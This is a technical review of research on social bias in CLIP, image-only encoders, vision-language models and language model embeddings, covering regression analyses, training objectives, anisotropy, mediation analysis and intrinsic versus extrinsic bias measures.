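Matched comparisons leave out most models. A regression can include them all by estimating each factor's effect while accounting for the others. Suppose dataset P has a small model with an effect size of 0.30 and a large one with 0.35, while dataset Q has only a large model, with 0.65. The dataset averages differ by 0.325, partly because Q has no small model. The regression estimates from P that the larger size adds 0.05, and attributes the remaining 0.30 to the dataset. If P had only the small model, no calculation could separate the two effects.

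Ghate and colleagues used this approach on their 131 CLIP models, which have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters and come from 26 datasets. Each model took 26 association tests of how pleasant things or social groups are in its embeddings, which gives 3,406 effect sizes. For result $i$ in test group $j$, the regression is

$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{data}}+\beta_{\text{arch}}+\beta_1\log P_i+\beta_2\log D_i+u_{0j}+u_{1j}\log P_i+u_{2j}\log D_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

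Here $P_i$ is the model's number of parameters and $D_i$ is the number of pairs in its dataset. The $\beta$ coefficients are fixed effects, which are the same for every test, and the $u$ terms are random effects, which differ between groups of tests. The random effects allow tests about flowers and insects to show larger effects than tests about race in every model, and size to matter more in some tests than in others. A regression with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed-effects regression. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is the unexplained remainder.

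The coefficients for the datasets are relative to CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs. Those for architecture are relative to a reference architecture, and those for size give the change for an increase of one standard deviation:

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data: DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| Data: CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Data: Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
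| Data: WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| Data: DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| Data: OpenAI | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| Data: LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| Data: MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
| Data: YFCC15M | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |
| Architecture: ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 0.072 | −0.031 to 0.174 |
| Architecture: vision transformer | 0.062 | −0.029 to 0.152 |
| Number of parameters | 0.010 | −0.025 to 0.045 |
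| Number of training pairs | 0.062 | 0.004 to 0.121 |

Ghate and colleagues count an effect as significant if $p$ is below 0.01. Eight datasets meet this threshold, but no architecture and neither measure of size does. They conclude that the choice of dataset predicts bias best and that architecture has little influence. A more common threshold of 0.05 would also have included the number of training pairs ($p=0.037$) and one family of architectures ($p=0.041$).

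### What the dataset effect may consist of

Most datasets hardly differ. Seven of the nine coefficients lie between 0.31 and 0.40, so the finding depends largely on the low results for CC12M and the high results for DFN.

CC12M's creators replaced people's names with a placeholder, and Ghate and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the bias. It may also have made several of the text tests less informative, because they compare European American with African American names, or men's with women's. A model trained on captions without names has little chance to associate names with anything, whatever it has learned about the groups. Results from the image tests alone would show whether CC12M models are also less biased towards faces.

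DFN consists of image-text pairs that a neural network selected from CommonPool. Ghate and colleagues infer from DFN's high coefficient that such filtering worsens bias, but DataComp is also a filtered part of CommonPool, and its coefficient is slightly lower than CommonPool's. The CommonPool models are also a poor baseline, since some of them were trained on filtered versions of it.

The outcome variable complicates all of these comparisons. Eight of the 26 tests are about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so a dataset can get a high coefficient partly because its models associate flowers with pleasantness. Effects opposite to the human bias count as negative, so a model with strong biases in both directions can average zero. Repeating the regression on the 18 social tests, using absolute effect sizes, would answer a different question that is closer to what most readers want to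 know.

The intervals are probably too narrow, because the random effects account for differences between tests but not between models. The regression therefore treats the 26 results of one model as independent evidence about its dataset. If that model is unusual for a reason other than its dataset, many of its results may shift together. A random effect for each model would correct this.

Some datasets are also tied to particular training methods. The models trained on Merged-2B are EVA-CLIP models, which start from pretrained encoders. The WebLI models are SigLIP models, whose loss evaluates each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing all the captions in a batch. The regression has no term for these methods, so their effects count as effects of the data.

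Finally, the formula assumes that model size has the same effect for every dataset. In the matched comparisons, a larger encoder lowered gender skew with OpenAI's data and usually raised it with LAION. If these opposite effects are real, the coefficient of 0.010 for the number of parameters could be an average of them.

### Bias and performance

Ghate and colleagues also compared the effect sizes with the models' performance on 35 image classification and search tasks. They summarise the result as a correlation of 0.3 to 0.8 between bias and performance. The high values come from tests that involve no people, in which models that performed better associated flowers and instruments more strongly with pleasant things (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82).

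For race, the correlation was 0.35 when the test used only images, and not significant in most other cases. For gender, it was −0.51 with pictures of people and pleasant or unpleasant words, and −0.27 with text alone. A positive effect in the gender tests means that women lie closer to pleasant things than men do. The negative correlations mean that in better models this difference was smaller, or had reversed so that men were closer. Neither these correlations nor those for flowers show whether better models are more or less biased.

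### Training objectives in image-only models

All of Ghate and colleagues' models learned to match images with captions. Image-only encoders allow a wider comparison of objectives. Sirotkin and colleagues compared 11 ways of training the same convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the same ImageNet photographs without labels. Geometric methods train the network on tasks such as recognising how far a picture is rotated. Clustering methods group similar pictures. Contrastive methods train the network to give altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings, usually while keeping the embeddings of different pictures apart.

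On 39 image association tests, the contrastive models each had 8 to 12 significant results at a threshold of 0.01, where chance would produce fewer than one. The rotation model had none, and one of the clustering models had two. A permutation test comparing five contrastive models with five others gave a p-value of 0.045. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that contrastive training strengthens accidental similarities between pictures of a group and pictures of an attribute.

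The contrastive models were also better at recognising objects, with accuracies of 57 to 72% against 49 to 58% for the other five, and most had trained for longer. Accuracy may explain part of the difference in bias, since a better encoder might separate any two sets of pictures more clearly. But it can't explain all of it, because one of the least accurate models, which learned to predict the relative position of two patches, showed among the most biases.

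*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* compared contrastive and similar methods with generative ones, which learn to predict missing parts of a picture. It concludes that generative models are more biased, based on the number of significant results. The effect sizes of six models permit a closer look. The table gives the average size of $d$, ignoring its sign, and the result of the skin tone test, where a positive value links light skin with pleasant things:

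| Model | Objective | All 15 tests | Without skin tone and weight | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Match views of a picture | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.13 |
| MoCo | Match views of a picture | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.11 |
| MSN | Match views of a picture | 0.61 | 0.50 | −1.09 |
| BEiT | Predict missing parts | 0.68 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| iGPT (small) | Predict missing parts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| MAE | Predict missing parts | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

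All three generative models have larger averages than the other three, though with so few models this would happen by chance one time in 20. The paper links many of the skin tone and weight results in early layers to brightness. Without the skin tone and weight tests, the difference between the groups' averages falls from 0.11 to 0.03 and the groups overlap. So, as with iGPT and SimCLRv2, the training objective may mainly determine how much information about brightness an encoder retains.

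Some associations changed direction between models. In DINO, European Americans were closer to pleasant pictures than Native Americans were ($d=0.84$), while in MAE, Native Americans were closer ($d=-1.15$). The paper gives MAE and MoCo as its example of a reversal, but both have negative values in this test. In all six models, women were associated with family over career more than men were, and Arab Muslims were closer to unpleasant pictures than other people were. These consistent associations are better candidates for patterns that come from the photographs.

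The same study tested whether changing the data has the same effect under each objective. The researchers used an image generator to make about 159,000 new pictures by repainting people in ImageNet photographs as the other gender. They then trained three already trained models for one more pass over these pictures. The association of men with careers and women with family fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in BEiT, hardly changed in MoCo (1.41 to 1.39) and rose slightly in MAE (0.59 to 0.64). When they trained two of the models from scratch on the original and new pictures together, the association fell from 1.25 to 1.04 in MoCo and again rose slightly in MAE, from 0.50 to 0.55.

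This suggests that the benefit of better data depends on the objective, but a change of 0.05 in a single model could easily be chance. The image generator may also have introduced its own stereotypes, for example by changing clothes along with gender.

### Size and resolution in image-only models

The paper also reports that larger image-only models are less biased. This is clear only for iGPT, where the average size of $d$ falls from 0.78 in the small model to 0.64 in the medium and 0.53 in the large. For MAE, the averages from smallest to largest model are 0.74, 0.76 and 0.63, and most of the final drop comes from the weight test.

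The average bias fell between the small and the large iGPT, but the bias grew in some tests. The association of men with careers doubled from 0.22 to 0.44 in iGPT, and stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 in MAE. In the test that compares European with African Americans, iGPT went from 0.54 to −0.77, so the bias reversed and became larger.

Higher image resolution also seemed to reduce bias. In BEiT, the average fell from 0.82 at 224 pixels to 0.69 at 512. Most of this drop came from the age test, where the score fell from 1.59 to 0.01. Without that test, the average only falls from 0.77 to 0.74.

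### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network first combines information from neighbouring pixels, while self-attention in a vision transformer can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, argue that this helps transformers learn gender from more cues. They trained four networks of each kind to recognise chief executives, engineers, nurses and teachers. One version of each network learned from pictures of equal numbers of women and men, and the other from pictures in which 90% of the people in each occupation were of the stereotypical gender. On a balanced test set, the accuracy of the two versions differed by 0.11 on average for the convolutional networks and by 0.17 for the transformers.

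However, Mandal and colleagues adjusted every layer of the transformers but only the last two blocks of the convolutional networks, which gave the transformers more freedom to adapt to the biased pictures. The transformers also learned the task poorly. The published differences imply that they recognised only 42 to 48% of the pictures correctly even after balanced training, compared with roughly 54 to 74% for the convolutional networks. Random guessing among the four occupations would be correct 25% of the time.

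On a second measure, based on distances between embeddings, the associations were stronger in the transformers when faces were visible, but stronger in the convolutional networks when faces were blacked out and training was balanced.

The difference was smaller within CLIP. In the same paper, Mandal and colleagues used four versions of CLIP to label pictures of men and women from a list of 100 occupations. For women, the three most frequent occupations made up 49% and 56% of the labels with the two convolutional encoders, and 54% and 63% with the two transformers. For men, the ranges overlapped almost completely. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, the gender skew of CLIP's convolutional encoder (0.197) also falls within the range of its transformers (0.185 to 0.233).

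### Why architecture may matter more outside CLIP

The finding that architecture matters little fits the other evidence about CLIP, but Ghate and colleagues could test only a narrow range of designs. All 131 of their models use transformers as text encoders and compare a single image vector with a single text vector, and only 17 have convolutional image encoders. Architecture varies too little among these models to explain much of the variation in their bias, even if it is important.

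Contrastive training also gives a reason to expect similar results within this range, because it rewards convolutional networks and transformers alike for learning the associations in the captions, such as one between women and nursing. An image-only encoder has no captions to match, so what it learns depends more on which visual differences its objective rewards and which it allows the network to ignore. In a generative vision-language model, the language model adds its own associations.

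Ghate and colleagues chose from models available in August 2024, before SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 were released in 2025. SigLIP 2 matches images with text but adds other objectives, including captioning, so results for CLIP are only a rough guide to it. They are less informative about DINOv3, which used no captions in its main training. Running the image tests on DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder would show how much their results differ but not why, because the models differ in both objective and data. To separate these two effects, a developer would have to train one architecture twice on the same photographs, once with captions and once without.

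## Comparing the results with language model embeddings

OpenAI gave CLIP's text encoder the same design as GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but trained it to match captions with pictures rather than predict the next word. This is close to a controlled test of the training objective, which few developers have run. Comparing the two models shows how different word embeddings can become within one design. Researchers have also studied bias in language models for longer than in image-text models, so the older results help to show which findings about CLIP are likely to be general.

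### What a fair comparison requires

Bias scores from two models are comparable only if they come from the same words in the same sentences, since a word's contextual representation depends on the words around it. The vectors must also come from the same position. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) describes tests that use either an average over all the words in a sentence or only the vector at the first or last position. In a model that works from left to right, like GPT-2 or CLIP's text encoder, the vector at the first position contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. When these models split a rare word into pieces, only the vector at the last piece can represent the whole word.

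CLIP adds markers at the start and end of a text by default, but many GPT-2 users leave them out. In Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, adding them to GPT-2's input raised the agreement between its seventh layer and human ratings of pleasantness to 0.76. Without them, the agreement was 0.43 according to the paper's table and 0.59 according to its text.

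The layers must be comparable too. As a word passes through GPT-2, its vector loses information about that word and gains information about the next word, so the top layer is poorly suited to measuring the word's meaning.

Finally, many language models are anisotropic, which means that their embeddings all point in similar directions. Self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between different embeddings, measures this:

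$$s=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

Suppose every embedding has a shared part with a squared length of 24 and an individual part, at right angles to it, with a squared length of 1. Two words with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. If their individual parts have a similarity of 0.5, the words have a cosine similarity of 24.5/25, or 0.98. The shared part shrinks differences in similarity of meaning to a twenty-fifth of their size.

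This shrinkage alone would not change the effect size $d$, because the numerator and the denominator shrink equally. But if the large part also varies between words for reasons unrelated to their meaning, this variation can hide the small differences that the test measures. The usual correction is to subtract the average vector and project out the few directions in which the embeddings vary most.

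### CLIP's text encoder and GPT-2

GPT-2 small and CLIP's text encoder both have 12 layers, but GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and the encoder has 63 million. Wolfe and Caliskan ran the same sentences through both models and compared the vectors of 10,000 words. To test valence, they gave the models single words and calculated how much closer each word's vector was to those of 25 pleasant words than to those of 25 unpleasant ones. They then correlated the results with people's ratings.

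| | CLIP's text encoder | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity of words, top layer | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Self-similarity of words, lowest in any layer | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Share of a top-layer vector's length in its five largest numbers | 39% | over 97% |
| Agreement with pleasantness ratings, best layer | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| The same, top layer | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| The same, top layer, vector at the end marker | 0.80 | 0.17 |

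CLIP compares the vector at the end marker with images, whereas GPT-2's training does not require its vector there to summarise the preceding text.

The architecture can't explain these differences. The training objective could, but so could the training text, which consists of captions for CLIP and web pages for GPT-2. Wolfe and Caliskan also point out that they can't separate the effect of contrastive training from that of training with pictures, and suggest testing contrastive models trained only on text.

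Wolfe and Caliskan found in *VAST* (2022) that correcting for anisotropy closes most of the valence gap. With words in the sentence "This is…", the correction raised the agreement in GPT-2's top layer from 0.32 to 0.76. In layer 8, removing two directions raised it to 0.87, almost the same as CLIP's 0.88. The comparison is inexact because the CLIP test used words without a sentence, and the correction might also improve CLIP's result. Still, GPT-2 evidently encodes valence about as well as CLIP does, in a form that plain cosine similarity does not fully capture.

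Newer studies of language models often use a valence direction instead. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) uses this method because anisotropy had made the measurements unreliable. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), projections onto such a direction correlated at 0.71 with human ratings from a list of 44,728 words. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports correlations above 0.85 for Mistral-7B and all six sizes of Qwen3, but no detectable match for three older small models. The studies use different words and references, so these figures can't be used to rank the models against CLIP. They do show that GPT-2's poor result with cosine similarity can't be generalized to language models as a whole.

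None of these correlations measures social bias. A model's valence scores for "rainbow" and "vomit" can match human ratings whether or not the model links a social group with unpleasant things. In *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, Toney and Caliskan (2021) found that the valence of words unrelated to social groups is similar across seven languages and 200 years, while gender stereotypes in the same embeddings vary between languages.

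Valence agreement affects how to interpret a bias score. If cosine similarity hardly separates pleasant from unpleasant words in a model, a test that uses those words can miss a real bias. After the correction in *VAST*, 8 of 10 association tests on GPT-2 showed stronger stereotypical biases. A higher score for CLIP than for an uncorrected GPT-2 might therefore mean only that CLIP's biases are easier to detect.

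### One bias in many contexts

An ordinary association test gives one number per bias, but a contextual model has a different vector for "nurse" in every sentence. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, therefore measured a whole distribution. They took the word lists from the original tests and collected sentences with these words from 500 million Reddit comments. In each round, they picked one sentence per word at random and calculated $d$. They repeated this 10,000 times and combined the results into a weighted average:

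$$\bar d=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2}$$

Here $V_i$ is the estimated variance within round $i$ and $\sigma^2$ the variance between rounds. The table gives $\bar d$ for four language models from 2018 and 2019. A positive value means that the first group lies closer to the first attribute:

| Groups | Attributes | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
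| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European, African American names (first of three tests) | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Men's, women's names | Career, family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
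| African American women's, European American men's names | Stereotypes of each group | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Guo and Caliskan conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased of the four models, and suggest that general stereotypes fade as a model adapts its vectors more to the context. But GPT-2's vectors also place weapons closer than musical instruments to pleasant words, and flowers barely closer than insects. Because GPT-2 fails these checks, its results are little evidence about attitudes to social groups. They also used GPT-2's top layer, where valence agreement is poor without a correction, but summed all the layers for ELMo, so the ranking compares different kinds of layer as well as different models.

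They also report that bias is strongest against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as African American women. The attributes in these tests are stereotypes of the groups being compared, which should produce larger effects than general pleasant and unpleasant words.

The p-values are mostly below $10^{-30}$, even for an effect of 0.07, because they are computed from 10,000 rounds. Those rounds reuse the same few words, so the p-values don't show that other words would give the same result. The choice of sentences matters more. When Guo and Caliskan used the same sentences for every model, BERT's association of men with careers fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and its association of men with science rose from −0.07 to 0.17.

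This kind of evidence is missing for image-text models. Blurring backgrounds and hiding objects noticeably changed CLIP's search skew, so its biases probably vary greatly with context too. A researcher could measure the distribution by drawing real captions containing "nurse" or "doctor" from LAION-400M, pairing them with randomly drawn photographs of women and men, and recalculating $G$ thousands of times.

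### Gender components in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender bias. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure how much of this effect passes through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it has when the sentence contains "man".

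The experiments on attention heads used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They then inserted the attention weights that the model computes when the sentence ends in "he".

In the small GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads reproduced the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. A network with random weights didn't show the pattern in its heads.

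The count of ten heads makes the effect look somewhat more concentrated than it is, because many of the other heads reduce it. If ten heads add 10 units, others add 6 and the rest subtract 6, the total is 10 units, the same amount the ten heads add, even though other heads also contribute.

Vig and colleagues also found that the separate effects of the neurons add up to only 4, compared with 112 when all change together. They infer that the neurons amplify one another. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, since the measure is a ratio. For example, if ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects of 0.6 add up to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by about 110, which is an effect of about 109. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results hold with other measures.

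The results from CLIP's image encoder partly match those from GPT-2. One head had a large influence on the labels of female doctors, but ablating all four selected heads left about half of the difference between women and men. The important heads are in the middle layers of GPT-2 but in the last three layers of CLIP. This difference may come from the methods, because the ranking in CLIP considered only what a head adds directly to the final embedding, whereas mediation also counts information that later layers pass on.

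The heads also differ in function. Some heads in GPT-2 link a pronoun to an earlier occupation, which has no close counterpart in an image encoder. Model size may also have a different effect. Vig and colleagues found gender bias concentrated in a few heads in every GPT-2 version they examined, while ablating gender heads reduced search skew much less in the largest CLIP model than in the smallest. Their results for BERT and similar models were mixed, and in one version of BERT the concentration appeared or disappeared depending on how they scored the answers.

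No study described so far has looked for gender heads in CLIP's text encoder, although doing so would give the closest comparison. A researcher could change "nurse" to "man" in a caption, copy the attention weights this produces into the original caption's run one head at a time, and measure how far the original caption's embedding moves from pictures of women towards pictures of men.

### Documents that cause a bias

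In static word embeddings, researchers can trace a bias to single documents. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* defines the contribution of a document $p$ as

$$\Delta_p B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

where $B$ is the bias, $w$ the embeddings from the full training text and $\tilde w$ those from the text without $p$. Retraining the model once for every document would take far too long. In GloVe, however, each word has its own vector, which training fits to a table of co-occurrence counts. If the researcher holds the other parameters fixed, removing a document changes only the vectors of words whose counts it affects, and a formula can estimate each change separately.

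The researchers tested this on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, in which science words were closer to male words than arts words were ($d=1.14$). Removing the 1,000 articles with the largest predicted contributions to this association, 0.07% of the total, reversed it. When the researchers removed different sets of documents and retrained the embeddings, the predicted changes correlated almost perfectly with the actual ones ($r^2\ge 0.985$), but the predictions were too small when the bias changed direction. One article that strengthened the bias listed new members of an academy of sciences, almost all of them men, and one that weakened it was about barriers for women in astronomy.

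So few articles could reverse the result partly because of a weakness in the test. Many of the most influential articles contain "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and a few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way. But the effect extends beyond GloVe. In word2vec, another kind of word embedding, removing the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the total, lowered the bias from 1.35 to 0.11.

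Co-occurrence is important in both word embeddings and image-text models. A purely count-based representation of the articles explained about 73% of the variance in GloVe's association scores across 2,000 random sets of words. The share of women in images with a given caption word likewise explained more than half of the variance in CLIP's gender associations. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases indirect links may explain some of the remaining variance. Some of the most influential articles contained synonyms of the test's science or arts words but none of the words themselves.

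Results from the two fields seem to conflict on how much data a developer has to remove, but the experiments used different criteria for removing it. Dropping about 10% of Google's image-text pairs to balance women and men reduced the largest gender differences only modestly. The newspaper experiment removed the articles that most affected one particular score.

Tracing CLIP's biases to individual image-text pairs would require a different method, because all pairs shape the same weights. Researchers could predict which pairs matter, remove them and retrain a small model. They would need several training runs for each dataset, because $d$ also varies with the random start. In the newspaper embeddings, its standard deviation across random starts was 0.12.

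### The same language model with and without images

Many generative vision-language models started as language models, so researchers could ask both versions the same questions. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (2025) compares such pairs, including Vicuna with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2 with Qwen2-VL, because training on images can change the language model's weights. It tests six abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning and safety, but not social bias.

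Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, used a bias test that would suit such a comparison. They asked models for a story about an imaginary person, attached a photograph presented as a picture of the user, and checked whether the character's occupation and other traits depended on the user's gender. On a scale from 0 to 100, gender bias was 27.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 37.8 for the older Qwen2-VL-7B and 35.1 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

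The request for a story doesn't need a picture, so a researcher could also give it to the text-only language model behind Qwen2.5-VL-7B, along with a written description of the user. For a fair comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B should get the same description, because a photograph may be a stronger cue than a few words.

Other studies keep the model and change only the input. In *Edu-MMBias* (2026), GPT-4o showed negligible bias when given written descriptions of people, but much more when given images, especially for race, social class and health. The paper calls visual input a "backdoor" around safeguards trained on text. This is plausible, but an image also contains details that a description leaves out. *Melange* (2026) sets up a fuller comparison across 23 models, presenting questions as text, as images, and as images with neutral text added. The last version shows how much the added text can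 offset any extra bias from images.

A blank image is a poor substitute for no image. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested models with text alone, with a blank image and with a full image. Text alone and full images mostly gave biases in the same direction, but on one measure a blank image made every model favour men, reversing the direction of the bias for four of them, including GPT-4o.

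Results from older fusion models also weakly suggest that images add bias. Ross and colleagues found more biases in embeddings from models trained with images than in text-only ones, and Srinivasan and Bisk found a shift towards men even when they gave the image-trained model no picture. A cleaner test would be to ask Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 the same questions without images and compare their answers and gender directions.

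### Why an association can change sign

Text and images can give opposite results even within one model. Averaged over 131 CLIP models, older people were closer than younger people to pleasant things in the image tests, but the text tests showed the reverse. Ghate and colleagues suggest this may be because the text tests use older people's names, which are rarer and may have less accurate embeddings, while photographs contain richer information about age.

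Their mixed tests narrow down the cause of the reversal. Like $G$, the numerator of $d$ has one factor from the groups and one from the attributes. Photographs of older people were closer to pleasant items whether those items were pictures or words. When text represented people, younger people were closer in both cases. The reversal must therefore come from how the test represents young and old people, not how it represents pleasantness.

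Names and photographs convey different things besides age. A name from an older generation suggests a period, and an older person in a photograph may be smiling. The language models in Guo and Caliskan's study also had only weak associations with young and old people's names, and the signs of these associations differed between models. Text tests with phrases such as "an old person" and "a young person", and image tests with photographs matched for expression, would show whether CLIP's two encoders really link age with opposite feelings.

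For race, photographs of European Americans lay closer to pleasant pictures than photographs of African Americans did, but not closer to pleasant words. Both tests used photographs of people to represent the groups, so the difference here must come from the pleasant and unpleasant items. Brightness, a known confound in image tests, could produce this pattern, because it can link photographs with other pictures but not with words. Repeating the image test with pleasant and unpleasant pictures of equal brightness would show whether the association remains.

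## Testing whether bias in representations reaches later tasks

An image search engine and a chatbot that use the same image encoder can differ in how they handle pictures of female doctors. Researchers therefore distinguish intrinsic bias, which they measure in the embeddings, using $G$ for example, from extrinsic bias, which they measure in what a system does with the embeddings. One extrinsic measure is the share of pictures of female doctors that CLIP labels as nurses.

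How closely bias in representations is linked to bias in later tasks depends on how the model is used. In zero-shot use, CLIP labels or searches for pictures without further training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) points out that no later stage can then correct its biases. Other developers train new parts on top of the encoder or continue training the encoder itself, which is called fine-tuning. This training can preserve a bias, weaken it or add a new one. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) used language models to test the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that biases survive this training.

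### From embeddings to search results

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied zero-shot retrieval in a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32), a larger one (ViT-L/14) and BLIP-2. They used portraits with neutral expressions and white backgrounds from the Chicago Face Database, which records people's self-reported race and gender. They blended pairs of people from the same group to obtain 1,000 pictures each of Asian, Black and White women and men.

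For the pictures of Black women, the main test works as follows:

1. For each picture $v$, calculate the association test score $s(v,A,B)$. Here $A$ contains sentences with the 25 most pleasant words, such as "This is the word happy", and $B$ contains sentences with the 25 most unpleasant ones. Divide the score by the standard deviation of the picture's similarities to all these sentences, as Caliskan and colleagues did for single words. The result, $d_v$, is the intrinsic measure.

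2. Retrieve the 500 closest sentences from a list of about 20,000 and average the pleasantness ratings that people gave their words. This is the extrinsic measure.
3. Rank the 1,000 pictures by each measure and calculate Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Other tests used sentences to retrieve pictures, or measured each group's share of the results. The table gives the average $\rho$ for each kind of test:

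| Query and results | Pictures retrieve sentences | Sentences retrieve pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness only, no social groups | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| A group retrieves the same group | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| A group retrieves pleasant or unpleasant items | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pleasant or unpleasant items retrieve a group | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The average $\rho$ over all 114 analyses is 0.83, but it differs considerably between groups. When sentences naming a group retrieved pleasant or unpleasant pictures in BLIP-2, $\rho$ was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. When the sentences retrieved portraits of the same group, $\rho$ was 0.53 for White women and 0.86 for Black women. Ghate and colleagues attribute the low values partly to how rarely people write phrases such as "Asian men" or "White women". Rarity can't explain why White women had the highest value in the first test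 and a low one in the second, since the phrase is equally rare in both.

The correlation can also be low when bias is strong. If all pictures of a group lay equally close to unpleasant words, their order would be arbitrary and $\rho$ would be near zero, even though every search would return unpleasant words.

The correlations tended to be higher in the larger CLIP model. For portraits of White women, $\rho$ was 0.88 in the larger model and 0.78 in the smaller one. Ghate and colleagues warn that larger models pass on more bias. However, $\rho$ also rose from 0.80 to as much as 0.88 in the tests without social groups, so the larger model may simply represent pleasantness more consistently. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

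### Two measurements of the same similarities

Both measures use the same cosine similarities, so some correlation is unavoidable. Suppose that the similarity between picture $v$ and sentence $j$ depends on the pleasantness rating $r_j$ of the sentence's word:

$$\cos(v,e_j)=c_v+k_v r_j+\varepsilon_{vj}$$

Here $c_v$ is the picture's general closeness to sentences, $k_v$ is how much that closeness increases with a sentence's pleasantness rating, and $\varepsilon_{vj}$ is everything else. The score $s(v,A,B)$ is then roughly $k_v$ times the difference in average rating between $A$ and $B$, and that difference is the same for every picture. A picture with a larger $k_v$ also has more pleasant words among its 500 closest sentences, so both measures rank the pictures largely by $k_v$.

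The two measures don't have to agree perfectly, because the closest sentences may be close for reasons unrelated to pleasantness. Ghate and colleagues argue that the relationship isn't trivial, since it varies so much between groups. That variation does rule out a mathematical identity, but the tests without social groups produced equally high correlations, so the similarities that both measures use could account for most of the 0.83. The overlap is especially large when sentences are used to retrieve rated photographs, because the top 500 make up more than half of the 900 photographs in the collection.

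Research on language models shows that the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias can depend heavily on the test material. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison that had found a strong correlation using the same dataset for both, but measured intrinsic bias on a different dataset, and the correlation disappeared ($r^2=0.025$). For word embeddings, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) then used the same words for both measures and found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech. Using the same material is reasonable, since measures of different biases need not correlate, but it also makes a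 correlation easier to obtain.

In zero-shot search, the embeddings alone determine the ranking once the query and the collection of pictures are fixed, so the correlation isn't needed to show that they matter. Changing the embeddings can show which encoder has more influence. When An and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, the gender skew in searches for occupations fell from 0.335 to 0.162, compared with 0.215 when they used it on the image encoder. In a larger CLIP model, the image encoder gave the better result, with skew falling from 0.315 to 0.204, compared with 0.276 for the text encoder.

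### One encoder, different levels of bias

Before testing whether bias survives adaptation, *From Global to Local* examines whether an encoder has a single level of bias at all. For 29 CLIP models, the researchers measured how often the correct caption was among the five closest to a photograph, separately for each group. They divided each group's rate by the sum of the rates to get a share $p_g$, and compared the shares of the $n$ groups with equal shares:

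$$D=\sum_g p_g\ln\frac{p_g}{1/n}$$

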